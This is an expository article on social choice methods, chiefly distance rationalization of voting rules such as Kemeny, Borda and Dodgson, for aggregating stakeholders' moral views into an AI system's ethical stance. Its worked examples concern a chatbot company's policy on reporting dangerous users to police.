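# Choosing a consensus ethical stance for AI by minimizing distance to stakeholder views

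## The problem: many moral views and one system that must act

Minimum-distance aggregation is a family of methods for deciding how an AI system should act when people disagree about right and wrong. A designer records each person's moral view as a mathematical object, such as a ranking of the possible policies, and defines a distance between any two views. The designer then gives the AI system the view with the smallest overall distance to everyone's. The mathematics comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into collective decisions, and much of it is older than the AI systems researchers now apply it to.

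Companies that run chatbots already face this problem. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged an account whose user had described gun violence. Human reviewers closed the account but did not tell the police. The account turned out to belong to the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. Fortune (2026) relays a report that a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to a Canadian minister that the reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary also described the tension between users' privacy and public safety, and said the company would refer the same account today under newer criteria. By April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set the threshold for referral at an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, with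 some flexibility where a user names no target, means or timing. Rijo (2026) reported that OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number.

One policy on reporting users has to cover every account, but the public does not agree on what it should require. For *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadian adults whether the law should make companies like OpenAI report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics with a chatbot. Of these adults, 32% said yes, even if the activity is only potentially illegal; 45% said yes, but only if it is illegal; 9% said no; and 15% were unsure. Among women aged 55 and over, 46% wanted companies to report even potentially illegal activity and 2% wanted no reporting requirement, compared with 21% and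 19% of men aged 35 to 54.

A *stakeholder* is a person or group whose moral view counts towards that policy. The *profile* is the full list of stakeholders' recorded views, one per stakeholder. The *ethical stance* is what the AI system is given to act on, which can be a ranking, a set of judgments or a set of numbers. Someone has to decide whose views to include. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) calls this the question of standing and separates it from measurement (how designers learn people's views) and aggregation (how they combine them). Baum also doubts that society has any single aggregate view to find. In Baum's example of a self-driving car that learns its speed from its passengers, the people who live with the pollution have no standing. The Canadian poll covered only Canadian adults, so ChatGPT users in other countries had no standing.

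### What a recorded view keeps and loses

The company could adopt one of three policies for the chatbot. Under *Early*, it tells the police at any sign of danger. Under *Late*, it tells them only when an attack looks credible and imminent. Under *Never*, it closes the account and tells nobody.

A stakeholder can rank the three options. A ranking shows which of any two options the stakeholder prefers, but not by how much. Someone who finds Late slightly worse than Early and someone who finds it monstrous may give the same ranking. *Distance based aggregation rules* (Wilson and Hadjibeyli, 2016) also describes formats that record less, such as a top choice alone or a division of the options into approved and not approved. The Canadian poll recorded only top choices, so it doesn't show what the 45% would have picked second.

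Yes/no judgments break the case into questions, such as whether staff may read a flagged conversation, whether a violent fantasy counts as a threat, and whether the police should be told. The answers preserve the steps between a person's premises and conclusion, but not how strongly the person holds each view. If the designer asks only for the final verdict, the steps are lost too. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026), a paper on crowdsourced moral judgments, criticizes this loss and argues for aggregating the justifications behind labels instead of counting the labels. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) offers a way to restore some gradation. It allows both hard constraints, which an action either satisfies or violates, and soft constraints, which an action can satisfy at several levels.

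An exchange rate between harms is the amount of one harm that a person regards as equal to one unit of another. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, ask how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using a gallon of gasoline. For the chatbot, the question might be how many needless police visits are as bad as one attack that a warning could have prevented. Exchange rates show how much worse one harm is than another, but they can't represent the view of a person who refuses to trade the two at all. The rates must also be consistent with each other, so someone who equates an acre of cleared forest with 100 gallons of gasoline, and a gallon with 2 bags of trash, has to equate the acre with 200 bags.

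With scores on values, the stakeholder states how far each policy promotes or demotes values such as privacy and safety, and how much each value matters. These scores form a *value system*. It records the reasons behind a view, so it can show that two people who both favour Late do so for different reasons. But the scores may not share a common scale, so one person's 0.8 for privacy may not mean the same as another's. Greene and colleagues describe a similar idea, the weighted goal, which is a condition with a number attached. Designers may add up the weights of the goals that an action violates or consider only the worst violation, and the two methods can rank the same actions differently.

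Finally, designers can show people concrete cases and fit the weights that best predict their choices. These weights are based on decisions people make, but they omit anything the fitted formula has no term for. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of decisions about who should receive a donor kidney, found that participants decided in different ways and that discussion revealed information about their decision-making that surveys often miss. According to the study, errors in the individual models can carry over into any group view built from them.

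### Counting rankings

Theorists have studied rankings the longest. *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko) gives the standard definitions. The *Plurality rule* picks the option with the most first places. With *m* options, the *Borda rule* gives an option *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last, and picks the option with the highest total. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

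Suppose nine stakeholders rank the three policies like this:

| Number of stakeholders | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Early | Late | Never |
| 3 | Never | Late | Early |
| 2 | Late | Never | Early |

Early wins under plurality with four first places, although five of the nine put it last. Late wins under Borda with 11 points, against 8 each for Early and Never. Late is also the Condorcet winner because it beats Early 5 to 4 and Never 6 to 3.

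Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. For example, a company might have only three stakeholders. The first cares most about safety and ranks the policies Early, Late, Never. The second is a moderate who leans towards privacy and ranks them Late, Never, Early. The third wants no reporting at all but thinks that if the company must report people, a low, clear bar is fairer than staff discretion, and so ranks them Never, Early, Late. Two of the three prefer Early to Late, two prefer Late to Never, and two prefer Never to Early, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever policy the company adopts, two of the three stakeholders would prefer the same alternative.

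In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty reaches well beyond majority voting. Arrow considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into one collective ranking, and set out conditions that such a rule ought to meet:

- It works for every possible profile, and always returns a ranking without cycles.
- If every stakeholder puts A above B, the collective ranking does too.
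- The collective order of A and B depends only on how the stakeholders order A and B, and never on where they place some third option.
- No stakeholder is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences the collective ranking follows whatever the others think.

No rule meets all four conditions, so a designer has to give one up, usually the third. Under Borda, for instance, moving C up or down in people's lists can reverse the order of A and B. Numerical records contain more information than rankings, so they can get around the theorem, but only if one person's numbers are comparable with another's.

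### Measuring how far apart two views are

A designer can ask how far each possible stance lies from the recorded views, instead of starting from a counting rule. This requires a *distance*, or metric, which is a function *d* that assigns a number to every pair of views and has four properties.

- *d*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0. No distance is negative.
- *d*(*x*, *y*) = 0 exactly when *x* and *y* are the same view.
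- *d*(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*y*, *x*). The way there is as long as the way back.
- *d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *z*) + *d*(*z*, *y*). A detour through a third view never shortens the trip.

Symmetry has some moral content, even though these conditions look harmless. A person who thinks that failing to warn is far worse than warning too often might want a move from Early to Never to count as a larger distance than the reverse, but a distance must be the same in both directions.

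The best-known distance for rankings is the *swap distance*, the number of pairs of options that two rankings order differently. Early–Late–Never and Late–Never–Early differ on two pairs, so their distance is 2. For the nine stakeholders above, the ranking Late–Never–Early has a total distance of 11: 2 from each of the four in the largest group, 1 from each of the three who put Never first, and 0 from the remaining two. Late–Early–Never has a total of 12, and the largest group's own ranking has 13. The nearest stance is therefore one that only two of the nine stakeholders hold. For the three stakeholders whose majorities run in a circle, three different rankings tie at a total of 4. Because the tie is symmetrical, distance cannot break it, and the designer needs another rule.

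### From Condorcet to Meskanen and Nurmi

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, provided the starting point in 1785 with a method that ranks options by pairwise majorities. He knew that these majorities could form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. He proposed a way to resolve such cycles, but it gives consistent results only for three options, according to *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*.

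In 1959, the mathematician John Kemeny used distance to define how voters' rankings should be combined into one. As the political scientist Hannu Nurmi explains it, if all voters submit the same ranking, that ranking is the obvious collective one. If they don't, Kemeny's rule selects the ranking they could all reach with the fewest changes of preference. Kemeny also argued for the swap distance in particular by listing five conditions that only this distance meets. Can and Storcken (2013) later proved that one of the five is unnecessary.

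Kemeny looked for the ranking nearest to the votes. Shmuel Nitzan's 1981 procedure instead looks for the nearest situation in which everyone agrees on the best option. Under swap distance, this procedure picks the Borda winner, a result that *Distance rationalizability of scoring rules* treats as the first example of the approach. Nick Baigent took up the idea in 1987. In *Distance from Consensus*, Meskanen and Nurmi (2006) then analysed a range of voting methods as searches for the shortest path from the actual votes to some goal state of consensus. The analyst must choose which states count as consensus, and Elkind and colleagues work with several.

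### Neither an average by habit nor a search for the truth

One extreme answer can distort the average of stakeholders' numerical views. Suppose five stakeholders say how many needless police visits are as bad as one missed attack, and answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 10,000. The average is 2,020, which is far from every answer, and the fifth stakeholder could push it as high as they liked by giving a bigger number. The median, or middle answer, is 30. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) reports the same weakness in moral judgments pooled from several language models, where a single outlier could badly distort the mean. The average minimizes the sum of the squared gaps to the answers, while the median minimizes the sum of the gaps themselves, so anyone who averages out of habit has chosen a measure of closeness without defending it.

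Taking the median of each exchange rate is not enough either. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people each give consistent rates, but the medians make an acre of forest worth 200 gallons of gasoline, a gallon worth 2 bags of trash, and an acre worth 300 bags, when it should be worth 200 × 2 = 400. *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) therefore selects the *consistent* set of rates with the least total distance to the votes. If distance is the plain difference between rates, the result is 200, 1.5 and 300. But if the voters measure forest in units 10,000 times smaller, the rate between gasoline and trash changes from 1.5 to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind. Using differences between logarithms removes the problem, because a change of units shifts both logarithms by the same amount, and the shift cancels.

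It is harder to keep the search for the nearest stance apart from the search for the correct one, because the two can lead to the same calculation. Condorcet assumed that a best decision exists and that voters make mistakes about it. Say that each stakeholder orders each pair of options correctly with probability *p*, greater than one half, and that all errors are independent. If a candidate ranking disagrees with the votes on *D* out of *N* comparisons, then the probability of seeing those votes, were that ranking the true one, is proportional to

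*p*^(*N* − *D*) × (1 − *p*)^*D*.

Each extra disagreement multiplies the probability of the votes by (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is less than one, so the most likely ranking is the one with the smallest total swap distance, *D*. Young (1988) worked out this interpretation in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* and added that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate when the aim is to find the single best option rather than the best ranking. With *p* = 0.6, the nine stakeholders' votes are 1.5 times as probable if the true ranking is Late–Never–Early as they are if it is the runner-up.

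The two readings treat the four people who put Early first differently. If there is a truth to find, they are probably wrong about it, and evidence that they know more than the others about violent crime would be a reason to give their votes more weight. If the aim is consensus, they have made no mistake, and the total of 11 measures how much opinion would have to change for everyone to agree. The truth-seeking reading also needs people's errors to be independent, which is a demanding assumption in ethics because people who grew up in the same tradition are likely to make the same mistakes. Conitzer and colleagues proved that every distance-based rule in their family gives the best estimate of the truth under some pattern of error. They also think it unlikely that a question like theirs about gasoline and trash has an objective answer.

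## How a voting rule becomes a search for the nearest agreement

Kemeny's rule looks for the nearest agreement on a whole ranking, while Nitzan's procedure looks for the nearest agreement on only the best option. *Distance rationalization* covers both, along with many other rules, by describing a voting rule as a search for the nearest profile whose winner is beyond dispute. Elkind and colleagues' definition can be summarized in four steps.

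1. Choose a *consensus class*, which is a set of profiles with exactly one agreed winner for each.
2. Choose a distance *D* between profiles.
3. Score each option by the distance from the actual profile to the nearest profile in the class that the option wins.
4. Pick the option with the lowest score, or all the lowest if several tie.

Most of the literature uses four consensus classes:

- *Strong unanimity*: all stakeholders submit the same ranking, and its top option wins.
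- *Unanimity*: all stakeholders put the same option first, though they may disagree about the rest.
- *Majority*: more than half of the stakeholders put the same option first.
- *Condorcet*: the profile has a Condorcet winner.

Each class contains the one before it, and a designer could add others, such as a two-thirds majority. The choice matters even when the distance stays fixed. Take the nine stakeholders from before, four with the ranking Early–Late–Never, three with Never–Late–Early and two with Late–Never–Early, and let *D* be the total number of swaps. The scores are:

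| Consensus class | Early | Late | Never | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong unanimity | 13 | 11 | 14 | Late |
| Unanimity | 10 | 7 | 10 | Late |
| Majority | 2 | 3 | 2 | Early and Never tie |
| Condorcet | 2 | 0 | 2 | Late |

To make Late everyone's first choice, seven stakeholders must each move it up one place, which takes 7 swaps. To make Early everyone's first choice, five stakeholders must each move it from last to first, which takes 10. A majority takes fewer swaps. Early has four first places and needs one more, which takes 2 swaps, while Late needs three more, which takes 3. Late wins under three of the classes and comes last under the fourth, majority.

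The choice of distance affects the result as much as the choice of consensus class. If the designer counts the stakeholders who would have to change their rankings, rather than the number of swaps, then under unanimity Early needs 5 changes, Never 6 and Late 7, so Early wins.

A designer who picks the majority class treats a question as settled even though almost half of the stakeholders object. Someone who thinks it is wrong to report a private conversation, whatever the vote, has little reason to accept the result.

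### From a winning option to a whole stance

In a strongly unanimous profile everyone holds the same ranking *v*, so the profile is simply (*v*, *v*, ..., *v*). If *D* adds up the individual distances, then the distance to it from the actual profile (*v*₁, ..., *v*ₙ) is

*d*(*v*, *v*₁) + *d*(*v*, *v*₂) + ... + *d*(*v*, *v*ₙ) = Σ *d*(*v*, *v*ᵢ).

Finding the nearest consensus profile therefore means finding the single view *v* with the smallest total distance to everyone's. The 11 in the table is the total for Late–Never–Early, the nearest ranking for these nine people. This case matters most for an AI system because the search returns a complete stance as well as a winner. The argument also works when *v* is a set of yes/no judgments or a value system, as long as the designer has a way to measure the distance between two such views.

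The other three classes return only a winning option. In the nearest unanimous profile that Late wins, the four members of the largest group hold Late–Early–Never and the other five hold Late–Never–Early. All nine agree on what the chatbot should do, but not on what it should do if a court strikes that policy down. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance Rationalization of Social Rules*, get a full ranking from such a class by ordering the options by score. They warn that the result can differ from the nearest ranking, and it does here. Ordering by the strong unanimity scores of 11, 13 and 14 puts Early second, while the nearest single ranking puts Never second. Early's score of 13 measures how good a stance with Early at the top would be, which has little to do with whether Early is the better fallback.

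### Why almost any rule qualifies

Many voting rules respect unanimity, so people who agree on that requirement may still have to choose among them. Nitzan (2009), in *Rule selection based on compromise with the unanimity criterion*, proposes choosing by distance. When voters are not unanimous, the compromise is the nearest case in which they are. This narrows the choice of rules only if there are limits on what counts as a distance.

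A voting rule is *compatible* with a consensus class if it picks only the agreed winner in every profile of the class. If every option is the sole winner under the rule in some profile, and the agreed winner in some profile of the class, then some distance rationalizes the rule through that class if and only if the rule is compatible with it. Lerer and Nitzan showed this in 1985, in *Some general results on the metric rationalization for social decision rules*, and Campbell and Nitzan generalized the result a year later.

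The proof is short. Hadjibeyli and Wilson write out a distance that Campbell and Nitzan used, which takes the rule itself as an ingredient. The distance between two profiles is

- 0 if they are the same profile;
- 1 if the rule gives a single winner in one of them, and that option is also among the winners in the other;
- 2 otherwise.

This is a metric because no two profiles are more than 2 apart, and going through a third profile covers a distance of at least 1 + 1 = 2. Now take any profile outside the consensus class. Every consensus profile that option *c* wins lies at distance 1 from it if the rule picks *c* for that profile, and at distance 2 otherwise. The options with the lowest score are therefore exactly the ones the rule picks. The search finds nothing new, because the distance already encodes the rule's choices.

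Suppose the company chooses whichever option all nine stakeholders put first, and chooses Never if there is no such option. All nine rank Never last, but eight put Early first and one puts Late first, so the company chooses Never. The rule is still compatible with unanimity, so by some metric this profile is closer to one where all nine put Never first than to one where all nine put Early first. A dictatorship is also compatible with unanimity, since the dictator's favourite wins whenever everyone shares it.

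Being "nearest to consensus" therefore does not by itself justify a stance, and Elkind and colleagues call distance rationalizability without restrictions vacuous. The theorem excludes only voting rules that conflict with the consensus class. For the nine stakeholders, plurality picks Early although Late is the Condorcet winner, so no distance can rationalize plurality through the Condorcet class. Even this limit disappears if the designer may also choose the class, because the designer can define it as exactly those profiles in which the favoured rule has a single winner. Bargaining theory has a similar result. According to *Bargaining solutions as social compromises*, a metric can rationalize any solution that wastes no possible gain and leaves nobody worse off than without a deal.

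Different pairs of consensus class and distance can also yield the same voting rule, so a rule does not identify a single idea of agreement. Once the search has determined the outcome for a profile, adding that profile to the consensus class can change the outcomes for other profiles. Hadjibeyli and Wilson show this with an artificial distance, but they note that the standard rules, including Borda and Kemeny, do not have this problem.

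### Building the distance from individual changes

The remedy that Elkind and colleagues propose is to allow only *votewise* distances. The designer first picks a distance *d* between two individual rankings, and then combines the stakeholders' separate changes with a norm *N*:

*D*(*U*, *V*) = *N*(*d*(*u*₁, *v*₁), *d*(*u*₂, *v*₂), ..., *d*(*u*ₙ, *v*ₙ)).

A norm turns a list of numbers into one overall size. Doubling every number doubles the size, only a list of zeros has size zero, and adding two lists never gives more than the sum of their sizes. The ℓ*p* norms are the usual choice:

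ℓ*p*(*x*₁, ..., *x*ₙ) = (|*x*₁|^*p* + ... + |*x*ₙ|^*p*)^(1/*p*),

with ℓ∞ as the largest |*x*ᵢ|. If three stakeholders would have to make 2, 1 and 0 swaps, the ℓ1 distance is 3, the ℓ2 distance is about 2.24 and the ℓ∞ distance is 2.

This restriction matters for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Meskanen and Nurmi rationalized this rule through unanimity, but with a complicated distance. Elkind and colleagues proved that no votewise distance rationalizes it through any of the four classes, provided that *d* treats all options alike and that the norm is symmetric and never falls when a voter's change grows.

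For strong unanimity, nine stakeholders are enough to see why. Suppose four rank the options Early–Late–Never, four Late–Never–Early and one Never–Early–Late. Elimination removes Never, and Early wins 5 to 4. For Early to win the distance search too, completely reversing a ranking must count as a smaller change under *d* than swapping its top two options. That is odd but not contradictory. The contradiction appears when the ninth stakeholder switches to Never–Late–Early, because Late then wins by elimination, but with the same *d* Early still scores at least as well as Late.

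With votewise distances, a designer can also read off some of a rule's properties from its parts. Elkind and colleagues proved that the following assumptions are sufficient:

| Property | Meaning | Assumptions that secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which view | A symmetric norm, and a class that ignores who holds which view |
| Neutrality | Renaming the options renames the winner and has no other effect | A distance *d* and a class that treat all options alike |
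| Homogeneity | Replacing each stakeholder with the same number of copies has no effect | Strong unanimity or unanimity with any ℓ*p* norm; majority with ℓ∞ |
| Monotonicity | A winner that rises in someone's ranking still wins | Strong unanimity or unanimity, with summed distances and a "relatively monotone" *d* |

Anonymity depends on the norm. If changes to the first stakeholder's ranking count ten times and changes to the other eight stakeholders' rankings count once, the combination is still a norm and the distance is still votewise. But under unanimity, with each change of ranking counted as 1, overriding the first stakeholder adds at least 10 to the distance and overriding all the others adds at most 8, so the first stakeholder is a dictator. Only requiring the norm to be symmetric rules this out.

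In the table's last row, a distance is relatively monotone if, when a stakeholder moves option *c* up, their ranking comes closer to any ranking with *c* on top by at least as much as it does to any ranking with another option on top. Swap distance meets this condition, but Spearman's distance, which adds up how many places each option has moved, does not. For unanimity and majority, a weaker condition is enough. The higher an option already stands in a ranking, the shorter the distance must be to bring it to the top, and Spearman's distance satisfies this. Monotonicity is a modest demand, but Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2010) point out in *Homogeneity and Monotonicity of Distance-Rationalizable Voting Rules* that the systems used in Australia and France can turn a winner into a loser because it gained support.

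Homogeneity can fail under the majority class with summed swaps. With the nine stakeholders, Early and Never tied at 2 swaps. If each stakeholder is replaced by three people with the same opinion, a majority requires 14 of the 27 first places. Early has 12 and needs two converts, which takes 4 swaps. Never has 9 and needs five, which takes 5 swaps. Early now wins outright, although the proportions of opinion have not changed.

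Strong unanimity with summed swap distance, which is the Kemeny rule, has all four properties in the table, but it lacks *consistency*, which a company working in several countries might want. Consistency requires that if two groups separately choose the same winner, the combined group does too. Suppose that in one country five stakeholders hold Early–Late–Never, four Late–Never–Early and two Never–Early–Late, so the nearest ranking is Early–Late–Never. In a second country six hold Early–Never–Late, five Never–Late–Early and five Late–Early–Never, so the nearest ranking is Early–Never–Late. Both countries choose Early, but when their 27 stakeholders are pooled, Late beats each rival 14 to 13 and heads the nearest ranking. Elkind and colleagues proved that unanimity with any finite *p* avoids this problem, so the designer has to weigh a complete stance against consistency between groups.

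How often ties occur also depends on the consensus class. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance Rationalization of Anonymous and Homogeneous Voting Rules*, show that with an ℓ*p* votewise distance and either form of unanimity, the share of profiles that are tied approaches zero as the number of voters grows. With summed distances and a less carefully chosen class, that share can be large, which they consider a drawback of the Condorcet class.

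### When a small change of opinion changes the outcome

A company that polls its stakeholders every year would like a small shift in opinion to produce at most a small shift in the chatbot's stance. In 1987 Baigent turned this wish into a condition called *proximity preservation*. Let *F* be the rule that turns a profile into a collective view, and let *D* add up the individual distances. For any profiles *x*, *y* and *z*,

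if *D*(*x*, *y*) < *D*(*x*, *z*), then *d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*z*)).

Baigent proved that no rule can treat all stakeholders alike, return the shared view whenever everyone agrees, and ensure that a smaller change in people's views never moves the collective view further than a larger change would.

Eckert and Lane (2002), in *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*, give a proof that needs only two people. Suppose one stakeholder holds view *a* and another holds *b*. If they swap views, each moves by *d*(*a*, *b*), but anonymity requires the outcome to stay the same. If only the first changes, adopting *b*, the total change is smaller, so the outcome must again stay the same. One stakeholder can therefore never alter the outcome by adopting another's view. Converting everyone to *a*, one at a time, leaves the outcome unchanged, and so does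 converting everyone to *b*. Unanimous agreement on either view must then lead to the same collective view, which contradicts respect for unanimity.

The conflict arises when the Kemeny rule is applied to the original nine stakeholders. If one holder of Late–Never–Early swaps the last two options, the nearest stance changes from Late–Never–Early to Late–Early–Never. But if a holder of Early–Late–Never and a holder of Never–Late–Early exchange rankings, which takes six swaps in total, the nearest stance stays the same.

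Eckert and Lane also strengthened the result by showing that anonymity and proximity preservation force the outcome to be the same for every profile, even if "nearer" and "further" are only comparisons without numerical distances. They dropped the numbers because adding up distances assumes that one person's change of mind is comparable with another's, which they think deserves the same suspicion as adding up people's utilities. The objection applies to every summed votewise distance, including the Kemeny rule's.

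The impossibility should worry a designer less if the condition behind it is unreasonable, as Huang (2004) argues in *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?* Huang showed that with three or more stakeholders, the conflict remains even without anonymity, so even a dictatorship violates the condition. A slight change in the dictator's view changes the outcome, while complete changes in everyone else's views do not. The condition also fails to capture the ordinary idea of continuity, since averaging violates it despite being about as smooth as a rule can be. Suppose two stakeholders answer 10 and 30, giving an average of 20. If they move to 0 and 40, the average stays at 20, but if only the first moves, to 15, it rises to 22.5. Huang would apply the comparison only where *every* stakeholder's view changes less in one case than in the other, which is a much weaker demand.

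That criticism is persuasive against Baigent's exact wording, but rewording has not fully removed the difficulty. The proof above works because *D* counts an exchange of views as a large change, while the result of an anonymous rule stays the same. *Proximity Preservation in an Anonymous Framework* reformulates the condition to respect anonymity, but the new version still conflicts with a very weak further requirement. Duddy and Piggins (2011), in *The proximity condition*, instead require that when a profile moves closer to one person's view, the collective choice not move further from that view. They found that, for one class of functions that merge individual values into a collective one, only dictatorships meet this condition.

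Nitzan's 1989 reply to Baigent, *More on the Preservation of Preference Proximity and Anonymous Social Choice*, gave a partial answer. It showed that proximity preservation is compatible with anonymity and respect for unanimity near unanimous profiles. The search for the smallest Σ *d*(*v*, *v*ᵢ) is stable there. Suppose more than half of the stakeholders hold the same view *v*. Moving the stance from *v* to another view *w* takes it *d*(*v*, *w*) away from each of them and, by the triangle inequality, at most *d*(*v*, *w*) closer to each of the others. The total distance rises, so *v* remains the nearest stance whatever the minority thinks and whichever metric the designer chose. This argument doesn't apply to the Canadian poll on reporting chatbot users, because no answer had a majority.

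## Which distances produce which voting rules

A designer who accepts votewise distances still has to choose a consensus class, a distance between individual rankings, and a norm that combines the individual changes. Each combination defines a voting rule, and several of these rules are much older than the idea of searching for the nearest agreement. To compare them, suppose that nineteen stakeholders rank three policies, A, B and C:

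| Number of stakeholders | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A has seven first places, and B and C have six each. In head-to-head votes, C beats both A and B by 10 to 9, and B beats A by 12 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner. The next table lists the main combinations from a catalogue by Elkind and colleagues and adds the winner each one produces for these nineteen stakeholders. "Sum" means the ℓ1 norm and "maximum" the ℓ∞ norm.

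| Consensus class | Distance between rankings | Norm | Resulting rule | Winner here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Discrete | Sum | Plurality | A |
| Unanimity | Swap, or Spearman's | Sum | Borda | B |
| Unanimity | Weighted swap | Sum | Scoring rules | A or B, depending on the weights |
| Unanimity | Swap | Maximum | Threshold | Three-way tie |
| Majority | Discrete | Sum | Plurality | A |
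| Majority | Swap | Sum | Majority-Borda | Three-way tie |
| Majority | Sertel's | Maximum | Simplified Bucklin | B and C tie |
| Condorcet | Swap | Sum | Dodgson | C |
| Condorcet | Swap | Maximum | Dodgson∞ | C |
| Condorcet | Discrete | Sum | Voter replacement | C |
| Strong unanimity | Swap | Sum | Kemeny | C |
| Strong unanimity | Spearman's | Sum | Litvak | B and C tie |

### Counting people or counting swaps

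The discrete distance is 0 if two rankings are identical and 1 otherwise, so summing it counts the stakeholders who would have to change their rankings. For everyone to put A first, 12 people would have to change, compared with 13 each for B and C, so A wins. The option that requires the fewest people to change is always the plurality winner, because the people who must change are those who don't already put it first.

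The discrete distance ignores the size of each change, and ten of the twelve people who would have to convert to A rank it last. Under swap distance, those ten need two swaps each and the other two need one, so A's total is 22. B wins with the lowest total, 17, because nine stakeholders need one swap and four need two. C's total is 18, with eight stakeholders needing one swap and five needing two.

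B is also the Borda winner, and the match is no accident. Raising an option from place *k* to the top takes *k* − 1 swaps, and with *m* options the Borda rule gives it *m* − *k* points for that place. These two numbers always add up to *m* − 1, so for *n* stakeholders

total swaps = *n*(*m* − 1) − Borda points.

In this case *n*(*m* − 1) is 38, and the Borda points are 16 for A, 21 for B and 20 for C. B leads C by only one point, so two of the ACB stakeholders could make C win by submitting CAB instead. The Borda rule also comes up in the training of language models.

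Swap distance treats every step up a ranking as equally large. A *scoring rule* lets the steps differ by giving α₁ points for a first place, α₂ for a second and so on, with points that never increase down the ranking. In the corresponding distance, a swap between the top two places has length α₁ − α₂, a swap between the next two has length α₂ − α₃, and so on. Raising an option from place *k* to the top therefore adds α₁ − α*ₖ* to its distance, and its total distance over all *n* rankings is *n*α₁ minus its score. The nearest option is the one with the highest score.

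With three options, a first place can count as 1 and a last place as 0, so the only thing left to choose is the value *t* of a second place. The scores are

- A: 7 + 2*t*
- B: 6 + 9*t*
- C: 6 + 8*t*

A wins if a second place is worth less than one-seventh of a first place, and B wins if it is worth more. C never wins, whatever a second place is worth, although it beats both rivals head to head. C is therefore the agreed winner at distance 0, but the rule picks another option, so no distance can produce a three-option scoring rule through the Condorcet class. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko draw the same conclusion for scoring rules in general in *On Distance Rationalizability of Some Voting Rules*.

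Elkind and colleagues proved that combining a summed distance with the unanimity class always produces a scoring rule if the distance meets two conditions. It must treat all options alike, and raising an option from a lower place must never count as a shorter distance than raising it from a higher one. A few scoring rules cannot be produced this way. Veto, for example, gives an option one point for every place except the last. If everyone ranks A first and B second, A is the agreed winner, but A and B tie under Veto, so no distance can produce Veto through unanimity.

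Some designers will collect lists of acceptable policies instead of rankings. Approval voting, which picks the option on the most lists, needs a different consensus class, and Elkind and colleagues use the profiles in which exactly one option appears on everyone's list. The distance between two lists is the number of options on one but not the other. If 15 of 19 stakeholders approve of a policy and no policy is on every list, getting that policy onto all of them takes four changes. (Removing its rivals takes none, since each of them is already missing from somebody's list.)

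### Adding up the changes or looking at the largest

The nineteen stakeholders can't show the effect of the norm very well, so take five stakeholders instead, four with the ranking ABC and one with CBA. The number of swaps that would put each policy first is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The fifth | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Maximum | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Minimizing the sum of the distances selects A, the Borda winner. Minimizing the maximum distance selects B, because no stakeholder has to move B up more than one place to put it first. This second method is the *Threshold rule*, which judges each option by the lowest place anyone gives it. B is nobody's first choice, but the fifth stakeholder ranks A last.

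B would still win if the group of four had four million members. Whether that is desirable depends on why a stakeholder ranks an option last. If the fifth stakeholder regards A as a violation of their rights, a designer may want that objection to count no matter how many people are on the other side. But rankings don't show how serious an objection is, so the rule gives a trivial complaint the same protection.

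Threshold also produces ties. Each policy has at least one of the nineteen stakeholders ranking it last, so all three have a maximum of 2. This will nearly always happen with three policies and a large public survey, so the rule is more useful for small panels or long lists of options. The maximum ignores how many stakeholders rank each policy last, which is four for B, five for C and ten for A. Any finite exponent *p* keeps that information, and B wins under all of them.

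Intermediate exponents are also possible. For the five stakeholders, squaring the swaps before adding them gives 4 for A and 5 for B, so A still wins. Cubing them gives 8 for A and 5 for B, so B wins. All the votewise versions of common voting rules that Elkind and colleagues know of use either the sum or the maximum, and they see no obvious explanation for this.

The maximum also produces *Simplified Bucklin*, this time through the majority class. The rule first looks for an option that more than half of the stakeholders put first. If there isn't one, it looks for options that more than half put in their top two, then their top three, and stops as soon as at least one option qualifies. None of the three policies has the ten first places it needs. A is in the top two for nine stakeholders, B for fifteen and C for fourteen, so B and C tie. (The full Bucklin rule would pick B, which has the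 larger number.)

*Sertel's distance* between two rankings is the lowest place at which they differ. Moving an option from third place to first is a change of 3, because third is the lowest place affected. Suppose that no stakeholder's ranking may change by more than 2. An option can then gain first places only from people who already rank it in their top two, so it can reach a majority of first places only if those people are a majority. The smallest limit that lets some option reach a majority is therefore the stage at which Simplified Bucklin stops.

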